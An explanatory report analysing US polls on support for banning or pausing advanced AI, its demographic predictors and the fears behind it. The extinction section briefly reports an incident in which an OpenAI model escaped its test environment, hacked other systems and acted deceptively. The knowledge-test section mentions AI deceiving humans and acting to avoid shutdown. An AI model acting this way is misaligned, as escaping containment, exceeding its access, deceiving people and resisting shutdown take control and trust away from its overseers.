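Support for the treaty was 81% in the program's previous survey, in March 2024, and then fell to 74%. The decline is probably too large to be chance alone, but the surveys were more than a year apart, and without a measurement of support before people read the opposing arguments, nobody can tell how many minds those arguments changed. The decline was also specific to a few proposals. Support for requiring companies to pass a government test before using AI for important decisions about people, such as hiring or medical care, fell only from 81% to 79%.

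A ban on one kind of weapon is easier to support than a ban on more powerful AI in general, because it would take nothing away from most people's daily lives and resembles existing treaties on other weapons. The survey tested whether people would still support a ban after hearing criticism of it. But it did not offer a milder treaty, such as one that allows the weapons under strict rules, so it is unclear whether support would hold if people could choose another policy.

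### Soft support or a firm refusal?

One reading of these results is that support for a ban is soft. When voters can choose standards instead, two-thirds of it disappears, and the remaining fifth of voters is no larger than in January 2025. Quinnipiac found 30% support for stopping AI in a question that also offered a slowdown, which is closer to that fifth than to the 63% who chose a ban over no regulation. Rethink Priorities warned in 2023 that some answers about AI policy might be "pseudo-opinions", which people make up on the spot because a pollster has asked. The near-identical AIMS figures for very different measures fit that description well. A politician who ran on a ban because of the 63% could lose most of those voters to an opponent who promised strict standards.

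The other reading, which the AI Policy Institute favors, is that the 63% firmly refuse to leave AI unregulated. A good argument for this is that people who prefer standards to a ban, and a ban to no regulation, can give all these answers without changing their minds. The three policies came out in that order in both of the institute's polls. These people would also accept a step as drastic as making it illegal to build better AI, at least for now, rather than let companies build it without rules.

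The evidence that people reject uncontrolled AI is stronger than the evidence that they want a ban. Support for a pause or a weapons treaty has shown little sign of falling when people hear opposing arguments, but support for a ban drops as soon as they are offered a milder policy. This is what one would expect if people mainly want someone to control AI and are flexible about how. It also means that their support for a ban depends partly on whether they believe standards would work. No question in these surveys described standards that might fail. Such a question would probably raise the share choosing a ban, while one that described a ban's drawbacks would probably lower it.

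What Congress does will determine which of the two figures matters more politically. Most of the 63% will get their first choice if it passes mandatory standards, but will be left with the option they liked least if it passes nothing.

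## Who is most likely to want a ban?

Americans who think AI is dangerous are much more likely than others to want a ban, and this belief predicts support far better than sex, age, party or education does. Most gaps between groups are under 20 points, and several nearly disappear when pollsters offer safety standards as an alternative.

### What predicts support

The most detailed evidence comes from the 2023 survey of 1,099 adults. Bullock and colleagues used regression to estimate how strongly each factor was associated with support for a ban, holding the other measured factors fixed. They measured support as each person's average agreement, from 1 to 7, with the survey's three statements in favor of banning smarter-than-human AI, the data centers that could train it, and sentient AI. The average score was 4.7, a little above the neutral midpoint of 4.

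The researchers built three models, adding more factors each time, and ran each for support for a slowdown as well.

| Model | Factors | Variation explained: ban | Variation explained: slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic | Sex, age, income, education, race, political views, and exposure to AI and news about it | 6% | 8% |
| Trust | The same, plus trust in government, in AI companies and in AI products such as chatbots | 20% | 28% |
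| Full | The same, plus perceived risk | 46% | 46% |

The share of variation a model explains ranges from 0%, if it does no better than guessing the average score for everyone, to 100%, if it predicts every score perfectly. A guess of the average score for a ban would typically be off by about 1.6 points on the seven-point scale. Adding sex, age, income and the other demographics barely improves the guess. The full model's predictions are typically off by 1.2 points.

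In the full model, people who perceived more risk from AI tended to support a ban more strongly. Perceived risk was the average of four answers, about whether AI is likely to cause human extinction and whether it may harm the respondent, people in the United States and future generations. One standard deviation more perceived risk went with 0.59 standard deviations more support for a ban. A standard deviation measures how widely answers spread around their average, and it was about 1.6 points for both scores. So if two people were otherwise alike but one scored 1.6 points higher on risk, that person would on average score about one point higher on support.

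Every factor other than perceived risk had a much weaker link to support for a ban. Trust in AI products had the next largest coefficient in the full model, at −0.16. Education, income, political views and exposure to AI had no statistically detectable effect. Perceived risk alone had a correlation of 0.64 with support, so it would explain 41% of the variation (0.64 squared). All the other factors together add only about five percentage points.

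People who trusted AI companies were less likely to support a ban, but this link disappeared once the statistical model included perceived risk. They probably opposed a ban mainly because they saw less danger. Distrust of the companies is also too common to distinguish supporters of a ban from other people. In September 2026, 74% of adults told the Quinnipiac University Poll that they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, well over twice the share who wanted development stopped.

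### The puzzle of trust in government

Trust in government had almost no correlation with support for a ban in the raw data (−0.01). In the trust model, however, each additional standard deviation of trust in government was associated with 0.20 more support.

In a regression that compares people who trust AI companies and AI products equally, those who trust the government more are also more supportive of a ban. The raw data doesn't show this pattern because people who trust the government also tend to trust AI companies and products, and people who trust those tend to oppose a ban, so the two tendencies cancel out.

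The published figures allow a check. Trust in government had a correlation of 0.50 with trust in companies and 0.39 with trust in AI products. The coefficients for those two kinds of trust were −0.11 and −0.39. Leaving demographics aside, the raw correlation between trust in government and support for a ban should be:

0.20 + (0.50 × −0.11) + (0.39 × −0.39) ≈ −0.01

The link between trust in government and support for a ban makes sense, since a ban is more appealing to people who think the government could enforce it. Two of the three questions in the government trust score were about whether governments have the power to regulate AI. When Bullock and colleagues used only the question about trust itself, the coefficient fell from 0.20 to 0.09. Belief that a ban would work may therefore matter more than general trust in government.

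The relationship may also have changed since 2023, because trust in government depends on who is governing. In January 2026, Fox News found that MAGA supporters and Republican men were among the few groups of voters in which a majority had confidence in the government to regulate AI. Republicans are now less likely than Democrats to choose a ban over no regulation.

### Does fear cause support for a ban?

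A single survey can't show that seeing AI as dangerous makes people want a ban. Some people may dislike AI for another reason and so agree that it is dangerous and should be illegal. Others may have supported a ban first, perhaps because a politician they admire does, and started worrying about AI afterward. The researchers also acknowledge that the survey's focus on AI risks may have biased people's answers.

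Agreement bias could also inflate the link, but it is probably not the main explanation. The slowdown score, which includes a reversed statement to offset this bias, correlated with perceived risk nearly as strongly (0.60). To establish cause, researchers would have to change randomly chosen people's beliefs about AI's risks and see whether their support for a ban changed too.

### Women and men

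The AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026) gives results by group for the two questions about a ban in its June 2026 survey of likely voters.

| Group | Chose a ban over no regulation | Chose a ban over standards |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 68% | 21% |
| Men | 58% | 21% |
| Age 18–34 | 64% | 24% |
| Age 35–49 | 53% | 20% |
| Age 50–64 | 61% | 19% |
| Age 65 and older | 74% | 21% |
| Democrats | 73% | 26% |
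| Independents | 60% | 19% |
| Republicans | 56% | 18% |
| Bachelor's degree or higher | 63% | 13% |
| No bachelor's degree | 63% | 25% |

The margins of error for these groups are roughly 5 to 9 points once weighting is taken into account, so small differences mean little.

Women were 10 points more likely than men to choose a ban over no regulation, but no more likely to choose a ban over standards. Men and women seem to differ on whether to regulate AI at all, since 26% of men preferred no regulation to a ban, compared with only 10% of women.

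The Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll suggests a gap of the same size. Bryson Gillette found that 64% of adults opposed developing superhuman AI for now, and 55% of those opponents were women. Women make up about 51% of American adults, which implies that roughly 69% of women and 59% of men were opposed.

Women were also more supportive of a ban than men in the 2023 regression, by about half a point on the seven-point scale. Adding trust and perceived risk to the model removed about a third of that difference, so women's greater worry about AI explains only part of it.

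### The minority who want development to go ahead

Bryson Gillette also profiled the 16% of adults who wanted development of superhuman AI to go ahead. They are a much more distinctive group than the opponents, who are so numerous that they largely resemble the country as a whole.

Two-thirds of those in favor were men, and 39% were under 35. About 22% worked in technology, 42% used AI tools every day, and 34% lived in big cities. They were also more likely than other adults to be Black or Republican. The opponents were somewhat older than average but typical of all adults in education and political ideology. More than a quarter of them had never used an AI tool.

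A further 16% had mixed views. They were mostly men, like those in favor, but leaned Democratic.

### Why polls disagree about age

In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, 73% of voters aged 65 and older were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41% of those aged 18 to 34. Gallup's 2026 survey seems to show the opposite, with 47% of adults under 30 thinking AI did more harm than good, compared with 39% of all adults. Young adults had changed their minds quickly. Only 30% of them held that view in 2023, when they were less negative than the average adult, and 36% did in 2025.

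Part of the conflict comes from differences in the questions. The AI Policy Institute asked about the risks of AI's growth, while Gallup asked whether AI does more harm or good. The age gap can change from one question to another even within a single survey. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,320 randomly recruited adults in June and July, 47% of adults under 30 expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next ten years, compared with 30% of those 65 and older. But the two groups were only four points apart on whether the government had done too little to regulate AI (74% and 70%).

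The AI Policy Institute also asked people to weigh concern against excitement, and the youngest voters were twice as likely as the oldest to be excited (26% to 12%). A young person who is very worried about AI but even more excited would not count as concerned. When Quinnipiac asked about concern separately in March, 80% of adults were concerned, with similar figures at all ages, according to Texas Scorecard's *Poll finds Americans are increasingly opposed to data center construction* (2026).

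Differences between the samples probably explain some of the rest. Fox News found that 84% of voters 65 and older considered regulating AI urgent, compared with 69% of those under 30. That gap is much larger than the one Annenberg found on regulation. Fox News and the AI Policy Institute surveyed voters, while Gallup, Quinnipiac and Annenberg surveyed adults in general. Young people who vote may well be more positive about AI than those who don't. The AI Policy Institute's opt-in panel may also attract young people who like technology.

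Young people can benefit from AI and still think it is bad for the country. In a January Fox News poll, 45% of voters under 30 said AI had helped them personally and 28% said it had harmed them.

Age is not a good guide to who wants a ban. When the alternative was no regulation, the oldest voters were the most likely to choose a ban, and those aged 35 to 49 were the least likely. When the alternative was standards, support for a ban varied by only five points across the four age groups. Older people were also slightly more supportive of bans in the 2023 regression, but that was before young people turned against AI.

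### Education, income and use of AI

Voters with and without a bachelor's degree were equally likely to prefer a ban to no regulation, but those without one were almost twice as likely to prefer a ban to standards. This is one of the clearer differences in the survey, and the Future of Life Institute's poll is consistent with it. In that poll, according to Bryson Gillette, an immediate pause until safety is proven was among the three most popular approaches for adults without a college degree, but not for graduates. Graduates may be more confident that regulators can make standards work, though neither poll tested this.

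The evidence on income has changed direction. In the 2023 regression, people with higher incomes were slightly more supportive of bans, but the effect was too small to detect in the full model. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll, a pause was the second most popular approach in households earning under $50,000 but was not in the top three in those earning $100,000 or more. Richer people also view AI more favorably. In an April Fox News poll, 54% of voters in households earning at least $100,000 had a favorable view of it. The newer results are probably a better guide, although people can dislike AI without wanting it banned.

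People who rarely use AI are more pessimistic about it. Annenberg Public Policy Center researchers found that 54% of adults who had not used AI in the past month expected it to affect the country negatively, compared with 29% of heavy users. The two groups differed much less on regulation, with 71% of non-users and 63% of heavy users saying the government had done too little.

Using AI may make people more comfortable with it, but people who dislike AI may also avoid it. Adults under 30 use AI more than those over 65 but are more pessimistic about it, which is some evidence against a simple effect of familiarity. In the 2023 regression, people with more exposure to AI were less supportive of a slowdown, but their support for a ban did not differ detectably from that of people with less exposure.

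### Is the party gap growing?

In June 2026, 84% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans said companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it. But the AI Policy Institute's tables show that Democrats were 17 points more likely than Republicans to choose a ban over no regulation (73% to 56%). When the alternative was standards, their lead was 8 points, which is small enough that chance could explain it. The institute calls partisan differences "negligible" and gives the widest gap in its survey as 11 points, on export controls, although the 17-point gap in its tables is wider.

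The direction of this gap may be new. In 2023, Bullock and colleagues found that conservatives supported bans slightly more than liberals did, before controlling for trust and perceived risk. That comparison was by ideology rather than party, and the questions were different, but Republicans seem to have lost any greater support for bans they once had.

*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that President Trump has resisted a slowdown because it might give China an advantage, while leaders of the companies building the most advanced AI have called for one. Trump's argument is popular with his supporters. In a September Politico poll, Trump voters were particularly likely to prioritize staying ahead of other countries, according to *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026). Respondents overall were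 split on whether to slow down at the risk of falling behind, even though 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity.

So far there is little evidence that the debate since September has widened the gap between the parties. In AP-NORC's late-September poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly, Labow reports. That 22-point gap is similar to earlier ones in Annenberg Public Policy Center figures on whether the government had done too little to regulate AI, which were 24 points in February and March and 22 points in June and July. However, the questions differ, and AP-NORC's interviews took place too early to capture any slow effect of what political leaders were saying. A firm answer would require results by party for the same question, asked before and after September.

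Neither party has a clear advantage on the issue, so voters may not yet associate a tough position on AI with one side. In the September AP-NORC poll, 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. Gallup found that the share of Republicans who trusted businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 41% in 2025 to 35% in 2026, the largest drop of any political group.

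## Which fears lie behind it: jobs, false information or human extinction?

When pollsters make Americans choose among fears about AI, more choose jobs, privacy or false information than human extinction. It is much less clear which fear makes people want a ban. Most polls cover fears and policy in separate questions, and pollsters hardly ever ask supporters of a ban for their reasons.

### Reasons in people's own words

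The largest set of written reasons comes from a daily survey by Jason Jones, a researcher at Stony Brook University. Since April 2024, 11 new people a day have rated their agreement with the statement "I support further development of artificial intelligence" (Jones, 2024, *Support for AI Development*, updated June 2026). By the end of May 2026, 8,551 people had taken part, and 5,965 had written a few sentences explaining their answer.

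Opponents gave very different reasons. One man who strongly disagreed with developing AI further warned of Skynet, the computer network that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films. Another said AI had ended his career as a writer. But some supporters had similar complaints. A freelance artist who had lost clients to AI still somewhat agreed with developing it further, and so did a woman who feared that it would leave most people with lower pay or no job.

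Both sides have these fears, so a list of everyone's fears can't explain why some people oppose further AI development. To learn that, a researcher would have to count opponents' reasons separately. Jones quotes answers to illustrate themes such as "useful" and "worrying" but doesn't count opponents' reasons, though another researcher could, because the data are public. Even then, someone who opposes further development may want something milder than a ban.

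Spoken answers give a better idea of which fears come to mind first. For Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, In Their Own Words* (2026), 1,087 adults recorded spoken answers to open-ended questions in March and April 2026. The most common worries were a lack of regulation, job loss, and the erosion of truth by misinformation and deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio). Extinction was not among them. These results cover all respondents, a third of whom were classed as "concerned but mixed".

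In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) came closer to asking people why they prefer a policy. They surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. In the group that read no political statement beforehand, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on AI and automation. Asked to write down why, these people mentioned job losses, a need for regulation or a general dislike of AI. But "intervene" could mean paying for retraining or forbidding something, so only some of these may be reasons for a ban.

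### How the fears rank

In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute had Americans pick their main fears about AI from a list. Jobs came first with 42%, followed by privacy (35%), false information (33%) and loss of human control (32%). Only 12% picked AI wiping out humanity.

Thirteen months later, 73% of adults told the Quinnipiac University Poll that they were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. The 73% is six times Searchlight's figure, and most of the difference probably comes from the format of the questions. Someone whose fifth-biggest worry about AI is extinction would probably not pick it from Searchlight's list, but could truthfully tell Quinnipiac that they were concerned about it. Quinnipiac also asked whether AI "could potentially" threaten survival, so people could say yes even if they thought the chance was small.

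The perceived likelihood of extinction also matters. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) had 4,800 Americans rate AI's risks in June 2024. Respondents thought catastrophic outcomes were much less likely than immediate harms such as bias or job losses, but expected both to have about the same impact if they happened. People with those beliefs would leave extinction off a short list of fears but still express concern when a pollster brought it up.

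People who give the risk of extinction low priority may still believe it is real. In 2023 leading AI scientists and company heads signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* sorts people's reasons for rejecting the statement. Only 23% of these people denied that AI would cause extinction. Others thought it was not a threat yet, and often added that other dangers were more pressing.

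Searchlight's list also split the fear of uncontrolled AI between two items, loss of control and extinction. A person who expects AI to escape human control and kill everyone could have picked either. The share who picked at least one is 44% if nobody picked both, but only 32% if everyone who picked extinction also picked loss of control. The published percentages don't include this overlap, so fear of uncontrolled AI could rank first, slightly ahead of jobs, or fourth.

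Some of the increase between the two polls may be real, because Searchlight's poll came before the public warnings about rogue AI agents and Quinnipiac's came soon after.

Quinnipiac also asked which of two dangers concerned people more. Fifty-two percent said people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% said AI agents acting on their own. Many of the 52% must also fear for human survival, because 73% of adults were concerned about it, and the two groups must overlap by at least a quarter of all adults. A terrorist using AI to design a deadly virus, for example, would be both a case of human misuse and a threat to human survival.

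When AP-NORC's September poll had people rate each issue separately, about eight in ten adults wanted the government to give high priority to protecting workers, and about as many wanted the same for human control of AI, Fortune reports. Most also gave high importance to limiting environmental harm, and slightly under half to competing with China. A Minnesota truck driver who took part told the Associated Press that his top concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks, and then brought up *Terminator*. Many people probably have both fears, which polls can't show if they make people choose one.

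The clearest ranking comes from a test of which fears would make people act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) showed 1,063 Americans messages about six kinds of AI risk, four at a time, and asked them to pick the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and extinction came last. Trippenbach works for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilize the public on AI risk, so it had no obvious interest in finding that extinction was the weakest message. However, the result is about motivation to sign a petition or contact a politician, and a person could find a message about jobs compelling without wanting AI banned.

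### Fear for jobs

Worry about jobs is widespread and growing. Gallup found that 79% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of U.S. jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025. A smaller share, 51%, were very or somewhat worried in May 2026 about AI replacing jobs that they or their families depend on, according to YouGov's *Most Americans say artificial intelligence (AI) development moving too fast* (2026).

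People who worry about their family's jobs are much more pessimistic about AI. Among the very worried, 74% were pessimistic about AI's long-term effects on society, compared with 48% of the somewhat or slightly worried and 35% of those not worried at all. Even if job worry caused the whole difference between these groups, removing it would lower overall pessimism only from 51% to 35%, so about two-thirds of the pessimism must have other sources.

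YouGov's published breakdown covers pessimism but not whether worried people also want a halt. The results by age suggest the link may be weak. Adults under 30 were the most likely to worry about their jobs, but they were less likely than people 65 and older to say AI was moving too fast (64% versus 79%). But AP-NORC found the opposite age pattern in views on AI's speed in September, so this is not strong evidence.

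Changes over time better support the idea that fear for jobs is a motive. The share of adults under 30 who expect AI to reduce jobs rose by 13 points in a year, more than in any other age group, and Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) also reports rising concern about jobs among the young. In Jones's daily survey, support for further AI development has fallen since April 2025, and faster among younger people. But according to Gallup, young adults also lost trust in how businesses use AI over the same year, so either change could have lowered their support.

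Battiston and colleagues tested whether such fears change what people want. They randomly assigned people to read one of three fictional political statements about the economic effects of AI and automation, or none. The pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, the optimistic one predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and the balanced one combined the two. The table shows how many percentage points each statement added or subtracted, compared with reading nothing.

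| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Mentioned job losses as a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 |
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 |

A message about job losses can therefore make people want the government to act, although the effect is modest compared with the 64% who already wanted this. Some of the effect may have come from the end of the statement, where the fictional politician promised policies to protect workers.

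The study also suggests that job fears lead people to favor policies other than a ban. Respondents chose among nine measures, including a tax on robots, stronger regulation, higher unemployment benefits and spending on education, but a ban on AI was not an option. All three statements, even the optimistic one, raised support for regulation by similar small amounts. Respondents could also sign a real petition at the end. Of the 3% who did, 52% chose the balanced petition, based on a promise to promote AI as well as protect workers, and 36% chose the pessimistic one.

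Other experiments found weaker effects. Heinrich and Witko (2025), in *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence*, gave people news about technology's effect on either routine or white-collar work. They expected the news to increase support for regulation, especially among people who did the type of work it described. The effect was modest on average but strong among people who knew more about technology, possibly because they could more easily picture AI doing their work.

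In an earlier American experiment, reported in *Automation and Public Policy Preferences*, Ladreit (2022) found that a story about automation did not increase support for government intervention. Arntz and co-authors found that telling people automation had caused no net job losses reduced their worry on average. But the effects on the policies they wanted depended on their earlier beliefs, and sometimes went in opposite directions for people with different beliefs.

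Trippenbach and colleagues offer an explanation for this gap between fear and policy. People in their focus groups cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The magazine The Argument found that voters opposed banning automation in most industries but made exceptions for software engineering and manufacturing, which already have the most contact with AI. Job fears may turn into support for a ban once people can see the losses, perhaps one occupation at a time.

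### False information and other misuse

False information ranks close behind jobs in Searchlight's list, and ahead of jobs in some polls that ask about each worry separately. Trippenbach and colleagues cite a 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 77% of Americans worried that people could use AI to stir up political chaos, and 71% worried that AI would put too many people permanently out of work.

False information is a weak reason to support a ban on AI, mainly because a ban would do little to reduce it. Existing products can produce deepfakes, and most proposed bans would leave those products on sale. Someone who worries most about fake videos has better reason to want labels on them or penalties for the people who make them.

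People seem to think of punishment first when the misuse is specific. Slingshot Strategies asked about an incident in which Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, shared sexualized images of women and minors. The answers, from people of different political views, were the most viscerally negative in the survey. One woman wanted everyone responsible in jail. That would mean enforcing the law against a company, which does not require anyone to stop developing AI.

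Misuse could still be a reason to ban stronger systems, because people who worry about AI-designed weapons may reasonably want nobody to build a model that could design them. Polls that put fake videos and bioweapons in one category of "misuse" can't separate this group from people who would be satisfied with rules on today's products.

### Fear of extinction and loss of control

Worry about extinction is the motive that best fits a ban on superintelligence, but it does not always lead people to support stopping AI. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 73% of adults were concerned about human survival and 30% chose to stop AI development, so at least 43% were concerned but did not choose to stop it. Even among the very concerned, at least a fifth did not choose to stop it.

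Support for a ban rises with perceived risk, which was the strongest predictor in the regression by Bullock and colleagues, though their measure mixes extinction with other harms. Temperament may also matter. In Jones's survey, people who said they were generally more willing to take risks were considerably more supportive of AI development. A cautious person might see more danger in AI and also prefer bans on many things, without one causing the other.

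In 2024, Hoes and Gilardi ran three experiments on how reading about extinction affects people, with 10,800 participants, mostly Americans and some in Britain. One group read five headlines and short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity, another read about its immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT rewrote real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the results.

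The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, a small change from a small amount of text. The researchers studied beliefs about risk, so their findings don't show whether the same headlines would make anyone favor a ban.

The experiments mainly tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, as some critics of AI companies argue. They found no consistent sign of this. In the second experiment, people who had read the extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that was borderline statistically significant after correction for the number of hypotheses tested. The third and largest experiment found a slight rise that could easily be chance. Participants still thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms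 than catastrophe, and that immediate harms were more likely.

These experiments are good evidence about individual readers, but institutions could also be distracted. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, points out that the experiments do not settle whether concern about extinction risk draws funding, expertise and regulators' attention away from present harms.

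Describing a real incident may make fear of extinction more persuasive than citing warnings does. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups held in July and August 2026, in which people rated a message as they heard it. The first version cited warnings from the heads of AI companies, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not. The second version instead described an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, in which an OpenAI model got out of its isolated test environment, hacked others and acted deceptively. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Catastrophe now seemed plausible in groups where it had previously sounded like scaremongering.

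That may explain why extinction did so badly in Trippenbach and colleagues' test, which took place in October 2025, before the incident. But the focus groups were small and not random, and Engagious changed other parts of the message at the same time, so the incident may not fully explain the results.

Results from the same groups also suggest that people don't need to fear extinction to support regulating AI. In the first round, participants supported six policies, including government testing and a compulsory "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe, but none of the six was a ban. Fear of extinction may matter more for a ban than for safety rules, because people would have to give up more under a ban, but this study can't show that.

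Loss of control is also a broader fear than extinction. When Slingshot Strategies asked about AI in warfare, people leaned against it. When asked about a specific case in which AI processed targeting data in Iran, more people were in favor than against, and they distinguished between AI that analyzes information and AI that makes the decision. Many of the eight in ten adults who want AI under human control may be thinking of decisions like these rather than extinction.

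### Distrust of AI companies

People might want AI stopped because they distrust the companies building it. Quinnipiac found that 45% of adults had no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 3% had a lot. According to Gallup, 27% had some or a lot of trust in businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025. Several of Slingshot Strategies' respondents expected companies to put profit before safety or the public good.

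But distrust alone can't be enough to make people want a halt, because it is too common. Someone who distrusts companies can support outside inspection instead, and 86% of adults in Quinnipiac's poll supported requiring companies to meet independent safety standards.

Distrust probably matters most for the choice between standards and a ban. Some liberals in Engagious's focus groups liked the proposed rules but feared that companies would flout them or that the government would enforce them badly. Anyone convinced of this has little reason to prefer standards to a ban. Conservatives in the groups distrusted bureaucracy and liked specific measures better than the idea of "more regulation", so their distrust of government could make a simple ban either more or less attractive to them.

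Part of the distrust is about money. YouGov found that 64% of Americans thought it unlikely that AI's economic gains would benefit everyone, and 69% of those people were pessimistic about AI's long-term effects. Among people who thought shared gains were likely, a majority were optimistic. The difference in outlook between these two groups is about as large as the difference between people very worried about their jobs and people not worried at all. Some of what polls record as fear for jobs may therefore be a belief that other people will collect the profits, a concern that a tax would address more directly than a ban.

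### Moral objections

Some people may object to AI whatever its consequences. De Mello and colleagues tested this in *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* by asking Americans about uses of AI including art, chatbots, legal advice and romantic companions. Most participants did not oppose AI. Of those who did, most said they would still oppose it if it proved beneficial. Attitudes to the different uses were also closely correlated, which suggests that they came from a general feeling about AI rather than separate judgments of each product.

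The researchers conclude that much of the opposition is a moral conviction, and that people find practical arguments for it afterward. Their later results on behavior give this some support. People who scored one standard deviation higher on moral opposition went on to use AI 42% less, even when it would have benefited them, according to a summary quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026).

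However, asking opponents whether proof of benefit would change their minds is a weak test of whether they disregard risks and benefits. Someone who believes AI companions harm lonely people may refuse to seriously consider that the companions could prove beneficial. The finding also varied by use. An earlier version of the research found that most opponents disregarded risks and benefits for only three of the four uses it covered (art, companions and legal AI).

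This kind of conviction can't explain support for a conditional ban, because evidence of safety would change those supporters' position. It better fits people who say nobody should ever develop superhuman AI. Some of them may object on moral grounds, while others may think no proof of safety could be good enough.

Objections can also be moral without being about the technology itself. Engagious found that "AI is dehumanizing" was a much more persuasive message than "AI is making people dumber", partly because people who used AI did not think it was making them dumber. A musician in Slingshot Strategies' survey complained that companies use artists' past work without paying current artists. The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of AI* (2026) reports that one parent in a survey of voters wrote that ChatGPT had turned a daughter against her family. The institute concluded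 that many Americans hate AI with a passion that multiple-choice questions rarely capture. However, it did not count the comments by type, and people who write comments are likely to have stronger feelings than those who don't.

A separate moral argument is that nobody should create a machine that can suffer. However, some of the support for banning artificial minds is probably fear of what they would do to people rather than concern for the minds. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) asked the public about AI with experiences of its own, and 59% thought it would be more dangerous to humanity than AI without them. Only 31% agreed that governments should ban such AI and 41% disagreed, while 66% wanted immediate regulation. Support for a ban looks much lower there than in the 2023 AIMS survey, where a large majority favored banning sentient AI.

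## Do people want a ban because they misunderstand AI?

Misunderstanding probably explains only a small part of support for banning AI. Many Americans are wrong about how chatbots work, and opponents of superhuman AI often say they know little about the technology. But in a 2025 survey that tested what people know about AI's abilities, high scorers were more opposed to superhuman AI than low scorers.

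### The case that people fear what they don't understand

Researchers who study attitudes to science call this idea the knowledge deficit model. *Acceptance and Readiness for AI Among United Arab Emirates–Based Health Care Practitioners* applies it to AI in medicine, on the reasoning that people with more factual knowledge judge risks and benefits more accurately and so have fewer irrational fears. Critics have attacked the model heavily, but some studies support it. In one, doctors who knew more about AI considered it more beneficial and less risky for diagnosing diabetes.

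The argument is strongest for a technology that most people know from films, headlines and perhaps a few conversations with a chatbot. On this view, they can't easily tell which stories describe real systems, so they imagine something far more dangerous than a program that writes text and want the government to ban AI. If this is right, people who know more about AI should be less likely to want a ban, and support should fall when people learn about it.

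Ignorance about AI is certainly common. In the Searchlight Institute's poll, 45% of Americans thought that a chatbot looks up an exact answer in a database. In fact, the language model behind a chatbot builds its answer piece by piece, predicting what text is likely to come next from patterns it learned in training. (Some chatbots also search the web, so the mistake is understandable.)

Bryson Gillette found that 55% of adults who opposed superhuman AI under present conditions said they had no knowledge of AI or only a basic understanding. An immediate pause was the second most popular approach among adults who said they knew nothing about AI and among those who had never used it, but it was not in the top three for adults as a whole.

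This evidence is weaker than it looks. The firm's other figures imply that at least 44% of all adults claimed no more than a basic understanding, so opponents differ from the rest of the country by 11 points at most. The database mistake also doesn't obviously make people more afraid. A database can't deceive anyone or resist being switched off, so people who picture AI as one have less reason to worry about losing control of it, and might well worry more if they learned how the models work.

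### Tested and self-rated knowledge

The Future of Life Institute's poll asked people to rate their knowledge of AI and also tested it. Respondents said whether AI could already do each of 16 things, would be able to in a certain number of years, or never would. Many knew that AI can recommend movies and translate correctly, and that it can't feel genuine emotions or run a successful company. Just under half knew that it can deceive humans, and fewer knew that it can take action to avoid being shut down.

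| | High score (12–16) | Moderate (8–11) | Low (0–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of adults | 24% | 61% | 15% |
| Opposed superhuman AI under present conditions | 72% | 64% | 49% |
| Wanted its development to go ahead | 13% | 15% | 23% |
| Called possible extinction a good reason not to build it | 79% | 65% | 48% |
| Called abundance and an end to scarcity a good reason to build it | 71% | 67% | 54% |

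The knowledge deficit model predicts the opposite of these results. Low scorers were also among the groups most likely to support unrestricted development, with 39% in favor.

High scorers were more likely than low scorers to accept both the benefits and the risks of superhuman AI. Across the six benefits in the survey, they were on average 8 points more likely to call them good reasons to build it. Across the six risks, they were 25 points more likely to call them good reasons not to. Some low scorers may have been paying little attention, which would lower their test scores and make their other answers less meaningful. But inattention can hardly be the whole explanation, because the gap was much larger for the risks than for the benefits.

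It is less clear that high scorers are keener on a ban. The 72% combines people who never want superhuman AI to exist with people who would wait for proof of safety, and Bryson Gillette didn't report the two separately by score. An immediate pause was the second most popular approach among low scorers but not in the top three among high scorers. But these rankings only compare approaches within each group, so a pause could still have had more support among high scorers than among low scorers.

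How much people said they knew was a poor guide to how well they did on the test. Four in five high scorers described their knowledge as only basic or working. Age partly explains this. More than half of people 55 and older said they had only a basic understanding, yet that age group made up 47% of the high scorers. Younger people, especially younger men, were more likely to claim working or advanced knowledge, but 36% of low scorers were under 35.

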